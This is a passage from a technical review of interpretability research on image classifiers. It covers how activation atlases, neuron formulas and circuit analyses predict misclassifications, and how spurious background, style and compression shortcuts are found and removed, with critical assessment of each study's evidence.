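In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) predicted errors that InceptionV1 would make, which is a harder test than tracing errors afterwards. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and used feature visualisation to draw a picture of the average vector in each cell.

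They also estimated how much each cell adds to the logit of each class, using gradients for all but the last layer. To compare two classes, they placed each cell according to the difference between its contributions to the two logits, which shows how much each cell adds to the margin between the classes.

For "frying pan" and "wok", most of the differences were unsurprising, such as the rounder and deeper shape of a wok. But the pictures on the wok side also included noodles. This suggested that noodles would push a photograph of a frying pan towards "wok". OpenAI reports that adding them to a corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time. The network detected the noodles correctly but wrongly counted them as evidence for "wok". Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

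Other comparisons revealed features that respond to two different things that look alike. On the map comparing snorkels with scuba divers, one picture on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic. The network seems to use the same feature for air tanks and steam locomotives, so adding a picture of a locomotive can change "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Another feature responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer changed to "baseball". The small ball provides enough evidence for shark to beat whale, but a large ball also provides enough evidence for baseball to beat both.

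They tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the model's answer to the class the researchers had predicted in about two out of five images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. The most successful human-designed patches worked up to 93% of the time, according to OpenAI. Because any patch also covers part of the object, Carter and colleagues compared each patch with one of random noise.

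These results are stronger evidence than a traced path because the researchers used the atlas to predict the wrong class. But they chose the patches by hand, tested only one network, and found that some promising pictures had little or no effect. The errors also came from pasted patches, so they don't show whether noodles cause mistakes in ordinary photographs. One could test this by comparing how often the network mislabels real photographs of frying pans with and without noodles.

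### Neurons described by logical formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) made such predictions from written descriptions of single neurons. They studied the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they searched for a formula that combines named concepts with AND, OR and NOT, rather than giving it a single name.

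A neuron counts as active at a position if its value is in the top 0.5% over the whole dataset. A formula is true at a position if the human labels there satisfy it. The overlap score is the number of positions where both hold, divided by the number where at least one does.

Suppose a neuron is active at 100 positions, "water" is true at 200, and 60 positions are in both sets. The overlap is 60/240, or 0.25. If 100 of the water positions are blue and the neuron is active at only 5 of those, the formula "water AND NOT blue" is true at 100 positions and shares 55 with the neuron. The overlap rises to 55/145, or 0.38.

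The search begins with single concepts and keeps the ten best formulas each time it adds another concept. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. It responds to sports fields in general, except football fields, and a longer formula that captures this has an overlap of 0.17. The longer formulas still leave much of each neuron's activity unexplained.

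Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 random neurons and judged that 69% combined concepts in a meaningful way, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some meaningful combinations had no obvious name in the list of concepts. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a list of unrelated objects but seems to describe the vertical rails they share.

The network tended to be more accurate on images that activated neurons with a higher overlap score, but the correlation was modest (0.31). This doesn't show that readable neurons make the network more accurate. The labelled concepts are ones that people consider relevant to scenes, so neurons that match them may simply be active in pictures that are easier to classify. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (−0.60), because the most readable neurons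 followed crude, unreliable rules, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

These neurons feed the class scores directly, so each has a known weight for every class. Mu and Andreas used the weights and the formulas to design misleading pictures. One of the main contributors to "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto", and the same happened in many of the other networks they tried. A neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The igloo change did not work across the other networks. Mu and Andreas suggest that the water error reflects a bias in the shared training data, while the igloo error is peculiar to one network.

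They made only a handful of these pictures by hand, and some depended on the size and position of the pasted object. They also warn against treating a formula as proof that a neuron encodes a concept or causes a decision. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and they extend the method to lower ranges. An igloo could therefore add to "clean room" through many moderately active neurons whose formulas don't include ice.

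### How many concepts it takes to cause an error

In ordinary networks, the evidence for a class is often spread across too many features for one misleading concept to explain an error. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each ImageNet class in a ResNet-50, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.46%. When they instead kept everything except those ten, accuracy was 55.22%, so a list of the top ten features leaves out enough evidence to classify more than half of the images correctly.

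Wong and colleagues replaced the final layer with one that uses about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. Accuracy was 72.24% with all of these features, 69.78% with only the top ten, and 10.84% with only the rest. People shown five of a class's features, but not its name, picked the image with the highest score for that class 63% of the time. With the ordinary final layer, they did so 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

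For each error, Wong and colleagues ranked the features by their share of the margin, which is how much each contributed to the predicted class relative to the true one. They could attribute more than 30% of the errors to a single feature, but most errors needed more than one. This network was built to be easy to interpret, and the original, which has a denser final layer, probably has fewer errors with a single cause.

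Single features had even less effect in an aircraft classifier. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight SAE features one at a time, each in the 50 images that activated it most. The margin shrank by only 0.113 on average, and the predicted class never changed. Suppressing random features had almost no effect, so the selected ones did carry some evidence. Suppressing a single feature might still reverse an error with a very narrow margin, but explaining most errors convincingly will probably require groups of features.

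### Correcting many errors at once

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, tried to find and remove groups of harmful concepts across a dataset. They began with the classes that a network most often confuses, such as certain pairs of flowers. They extracted visual concepts from one of the network's hidden layers and used CLIP to match these to short phrases written by a language model, which gave every image a score for each phrase. They then trained a weighted sum of the scores to imitate the network's answers for those classes.

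In this simpler model, they looked for phrases that shrank the margin between the true class and the wrong one, either by lowering the true class's score or by raising the wrong one's. They added up each phrase's effects over the validation images and set the weights of the most harmful phrases to zero. They then trained the original network to imitate the corrected model on the confused classes while keeping its old answers on the others.

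On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, this corrected 34, 59 and 51 test errors in three networks. The largest gain in accuracy on any dataset was 2.64 percentage points, and most gains were below one point. No such corrections were reported for the schipperke experiment or the concept graph, but it is less certain here that removing the identified concepts caused the corrections.

In the most useful check, the researchers replaced the harmful phrases with random ones. Averaged over two networks and three datasets, accuracy rose by about 0.7 percentage points with the chosen phrases and 0.3 with random ones. So the choice of concepts helps, but a good part of the improvement comes from something else, perhaps the additional training. The flower results also suggest this, since 52 of the 144 corrected errors did not involve any of the confused classes the researchers had targeted.

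One of the corrected images shows a sword lily that the network had labelled a bougainvillea. Xiong and colleagues attribute the error to the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", whose score fell from 0.11 to 0.05 after the correction. A spadix is the fleshy spike of plants such as the arum lily, and neither sword lilies nor bougainvilleas have one. The network may well have relied on a similar-looking feature in the centre of both flowers, but the phrase misdescribes it. The correction could still work because it changes weights, whether or not the phrase is accurate.

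A better test would apply the same methods to errors and correct answers side by side. Żukowska and colleagues extracted each class circuit from 128 photographs that the network had classified correctly, so these circuits show how recognition normally works. Researchers could extract a second circuit from misclassified photographs of the same class and look for the earliest point where the two differ. They could then copy the activations at that point from a correctly classified photograph into a misclassified one. If this restored the right label, and copying the same number of activations at other points did not, they would have located the fault. Chen and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness on a quantity such as one class's logit. For errors, the margin between the wrong class and the true one would be a better measure, because a circuit can reproduce the wrong class's logit perfectly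 and still omit the reason the true class scored lower.

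## How background concepts cause errors, and how they are removed

The noodles that led the model to label a frying pan a "wok" are a spurious concept, which a model uses as evidence for a class although it does not define that class. Such concepts often come from an object's surroundings. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds contain a bird feeder, and another 15% contain part of one. Each photograph has a single label for the whole picture, so the label does not distinguish the bird from the feeder.

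The feeder can also slow learning about the bird. For each training image, the push on the correct class's logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. Suppose the bird's features give *p* = 0.6, and a positive weight for the feeder raises this to 0.95. The push falls from 0.4 to 0.05, so the weights for the beak and wings change much less. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this as the usual way classifiers come to rely on shortcuts. They fit the many examples where the shortcut works, then overfit to the few where it fails.

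A feeder is useful evidence of a hummingbird when the bird is blurred or partly hidden, and people use context in the same way. But a feeder also raises the hummingbird logit when there is no hummingbird in the image, which can cause errors.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious concepts in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they multiplied the activations in the layer before the class scores by their weights for that class. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products vary most among the class's training images. This splits the logit of class *k* into

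*z*(*k*) = constant + *α*₁ + *α*₂ + …

where each *α* is one component's contribution. For "hummingbird", one component responded to feeders. A person looked at ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

The researchers then searched a collection of 9 million photographs for images that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled graffiti with no train as "freight car" and feeders with no bird as "hummingbird". This is much better evidence than a heatmap over the background because it shows that the surroundings alone can produce the label.

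Some of the feeders had bees on them. "Bee" is an ImageNet class, so the classifiers could have answered correctly, but they still chose "hummingbird". Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". Errors like these lower accuracy on the ordinary test set. Labelling an empty feeder "hummingbird" does not, because the set has few pictures of empty feeders. That fault can therefore go unnoticed until someone uses the model elsewhere.

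To compare models, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such images for each of 100 spurious features. For hummingbirds, they measured how well a model's probability for "hummingbird" separates images of real hummingbirds from images of feeders alone, and they did the same for the other features. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 0.850, while one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has a separate class for bird feeders, scored 0.917. They kept only images that at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled, so the scores make errors caused by ordinary feeders look more common than they are.

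Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive:

*z*′(*k*) = *z*(*k*) − Σ max(*α*, 0)

where the sum runs over the spurious components of class *k*. For the network they used to find the features, this raised the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Part of that loss is harmless. In some test images labelled "puck", the puck lies outside the cropped picture, so the network could only have been right by using the surroundings.

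### A rule for finding shortcuts automatically

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid human inspection by using the weights of their cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For each class, they find the main concept, which is the one that most influences the logit. For every earlier concept, they then check its weight to the main concept and how often the two are active together in images of the class. They call a concept spurious if its weight is high but it rarely occurs with the main concept, and causal if both values are high.

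In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the rule identified graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and a bird feeder as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Chen and colleagues show only these two classes, and Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported both shortcuts. The rule can recover known cases, but its rates of false alarms and misses are unknown.

Both kinds of mistake seem likely. The table compares graffiti with two hypothetical concepts that would have high weights.

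| Concept | Class | In images of the class | Without the class | Rule's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | freight car | sometimes | often | spurious |
| Extended tongue | hummingbird | rarely | almost never | spurious |
| Railway track | freight car | nearly always | often | causal |

The rule flags concepts that appear in few images of a class, but a shortcut is unreliable because it often appears in images of other things. The rule would therefore wrongly flag a hummingbird's long tongue, which few photographs show but which is excellent evidence when visible. It would also miss the railway track, which appears under almost every freight car but also under passenger trains. Counting how often each concept appears in images of other things would help to separate the tongue from unreliable concepts such as graffiti. Chen and colleagues combined photographs from three datasets to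 avoid the bias of any one, but this doesn't help with the track if freight cars stand on tracks in all three.

Chen and colleagues' circuit weights include a factor for how often two concepts are active together. If the rule uses these weights, as their description suggests, it flags a rare shortcut only when the shortcut's raw weight is exceptionally large.

### Repairing a classifier of waterbirds

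Waterbirds, the standard test of background shortcuts, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). *ExMap* (2024) lists gulls, puffins and mallards among the waterbirds. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) reports that 95% of the training images of each class have the matching background, while the test images of each class are split equally between land and water.

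A classifier that looked only at the background would therefore score 95% in training and 50% on the test. It would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so researchers usually report accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Chen and colleagues started with a linear probe that classifies birds from CLIP's last layer. They traced one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. Features in both circuits should help to identify birds whatever the background, so they kept these and set the rest to their average values:

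ablated features = (*C*(water) ∪ *C*(land)) \ (*C*(water) ∩ *C*(land))

The table compares the result with other interventions. SpLiCE represents CLIP's final image vector as a weighted sum of named concepts, and researchers removed "bamboo", "forest" and similar concepts from that sum by hand. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure for the two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) as for the CLT.

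| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CLT circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The random control is good because Chen and colleagues randomly drew the same number of highly active concepts. Removing these made the probe much worse on waterbirds, so the CLT's gain depends on which concepts it removed. The control also raised accuracy on landbirds to 1.00, which suggests that general damage makes this probe more likely to predict "landbird".

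An intervention could also push the probe the other way, towards "waterbird". This is a problem for the main result because both reported groups have land backgrounds. Adding a constant to the "waterbird" logit would also correct some waterbirds on land and spoil a few landbirds, without reducing the probe's reliance on the background. Results for the two groups with water backgrounds would settle this. Landbirds on water should improve if the repair removes the background's influence, but get worse if it merely favours "waterbird". *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports the same two land-background groups. There is precedent for reporting all four, as the concept interventions in *Discover-then-Name* (2024) and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) do.

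I would also expect the two circuits to differ in more than their backgrounds.

Most training images with water also show a waterbird, so a feature for webbed feet may appear only in the water circuit and be removed along with the features for waves. Tracing each circuit from equal numbers of waterbird and landbird images would avoid this.

### Removing one feature by hand

Kim and colleagues, who developed the residual replacement model, tested a simpler repair on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels. They chose seven classes with known shortcuts and traced the circuit for one image of each. In the freight-car circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels all feed the final "freight car" feature. For each class, they picked one spurious feature by eye and ablated it. The ablated features included graffiti, the bird feeder, eucalyptus for "koala" and a tennis court or player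 for "racket".

The average score for these classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904 on the test that Neuhaus and colleagues devised, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). A feature found in one photograph therefore works for many others. SpuFix reached 0.917, but it needs all of a class's training images to find its components. These scores measure how well a model separates objects from their usual surroundings, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy on Waterbirds. As a control, ablating the container or wheel feature instead would show how much of the gain is specific to graffiti.

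### Retraining and reweighting

On Waterbirds, methods that retrain part of the model do much better than the circuit repair. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% for a linear probe on a CLIP CNN. Retraining the last layer on data with balanced groups (DFR) raised this to 91.3%. The features evidently contained enough information about the birds, but the probe had given too much weight to the background.

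Other methods change the training data or how much each image counts:

- *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives more weight to birds on unusual backgrounds and reaches 90.9%. Without background labels for the validation images, it still reaches 89.3%.
- *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) generates new backgrounds for the training images and reaches 92.5%. Accuracy falls to 89.6% without a first stage that trains the network to give similar vectors to the same bird on different backgrounds.

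These studies use different networks, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap to the CLT's 71% is large. The circuit repair has the advantage of leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. It still requires labels for which training images have land or water backgrounds, so it saves less labelling than the word "automated" suggests. It may be more useful when every training image has the matching background, which leaves no unusual examples to reweight. In that case, the linear probe in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.3%.

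A gain of this size may not require tracing a circuit. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removed background concepts directly from CLIP's final image vector and improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%, close to the CLT's 23 percentage points. That experiment classified birds using text prompts instead of a trained probe, so the starting points differ. Rescaling the features before training the probe can also help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) does this so that no direction dominates merely because it varies more.

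Retraining is not always the most effective correction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several corrections across datasets. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst, generally beat DFR but sometimes needed more than a thousand passes through the data. Two methods that use explanations of the model to guide the correction usually brought larger improvements than either. Group DRO's improvements on rare groups also came with lower confidence, and sometimes lower accuracy, on common ones.

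In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained transformer did not seem to learn the Waterbirds shortcut. A repair tested on such a model would have little to remove, so a high score afterwards is evidence that the repair worked only if the score before it was lower.

### Where in the network to intervene

Evidence from the background doesn't stay in the background. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of images, one with a cue such as a water background and one without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second image. They then measured how much of the cue's effect on the logit this removed:

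*W* = (logit with cue − logit after replacement) / (logit with cue − logit without cue)

Suppose the "waterbird" logit is 10 with the water and 6 without it. *W* is 0.75 if replacement in an early layer lowers the logit to 7, and 0.1 if replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 9.6.

Wang and Lu found that the difference between the two images first spreads beyond the cue's location while *W* stays high. In later layers, *W* falls and stays low because other positions now hold enough of the evidence to keep the answer the same. In a transformer, for example, attention may already have moved information about water into the class token, so blanking out the background patches late in the network would have little effect.

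Removing a concept late does not have to fail, because researchers can ablate a "water" feature at every position, including the class token. Chen and colleagues suggest that SpLiCE is weaker than their method because it changes only the last layer. Their results don't fit that explanation well, since the SAEs also acted on intermediate layers and did worse than SpLiCE. The choice of concepts probably matters at least as much as the depth.

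### When style is the shortcut

Style, like background, can become a shortcut if a class appears mostly in one style during training. The CLIP models that had seen only some classes as sketches may have learned such a shortcut. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Stylized Meta-Album*. They used style transfer to render 12 image collections, including birds, plants and aircraft, in 20 styles, ranging from kinds of painting to natural scenes such as clouds. They then paired each class with one style and kept only a small share of its training images in the other styles. The test images covered all combinations of class and style equally.

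With two classes, two styles and a strong bias, methods that balanced the class-style groups generally had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. Discarding images until all groups were the same size often worked best, and sometimes beat every other method by a large margin. As the bias weakened, the methods became about equally good. This is direct evidence that classifiers use style as a shortcut, because balancing the groups changes how well style predicts the class. The comparison doesn't show which features are responsible. They could respond to colour, brushwork or something else that style transfer adds.

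Ordinary training also caught up when Mussard and colleagues increased the number of classes and styles to 12. They suggest that variety teaches the network to rely less on style, but adding styles in their design also weakens the shortcut. If each class keeps all its images in one main style and 10% of its images in each of the others, the main style accounts for 1/(1 + 0.1) = 91% of a class with two styles, but only 1/(1 + 1.1) = 48% with 12. Keeping the main style's share fixed while adding styles would test the effect of variety on its own. Worst-group accuracy was also close to zero for most methods on some of the harder collections, so those methods look equal there because they all fail.

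Traces of how an image was made can act as shortcuts even when people can't see them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied how often training images had their class's setting. The more often they did, the less accurate a ResNet-50 was on ordinary test images, and the more accurate it was on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, information about compression became harder to read in the later layers. In a network trained with a strong link between setting and class, this information became easier to read through all the layers, as one would expect if the network used it to choose the class.

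Natural image collections contain weaker links of this kind. In a large set of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style networks on subsets where such links were stronger or weaker than usual. Camera differences interfered more with recognition when the links were stronger.

Reducing this sensitivity also helped with artistic images. Training a ResNet-50 with added colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Those changes also make fine texture and colour less reliable during training, so the gain may come partly from greater reliance on shape.
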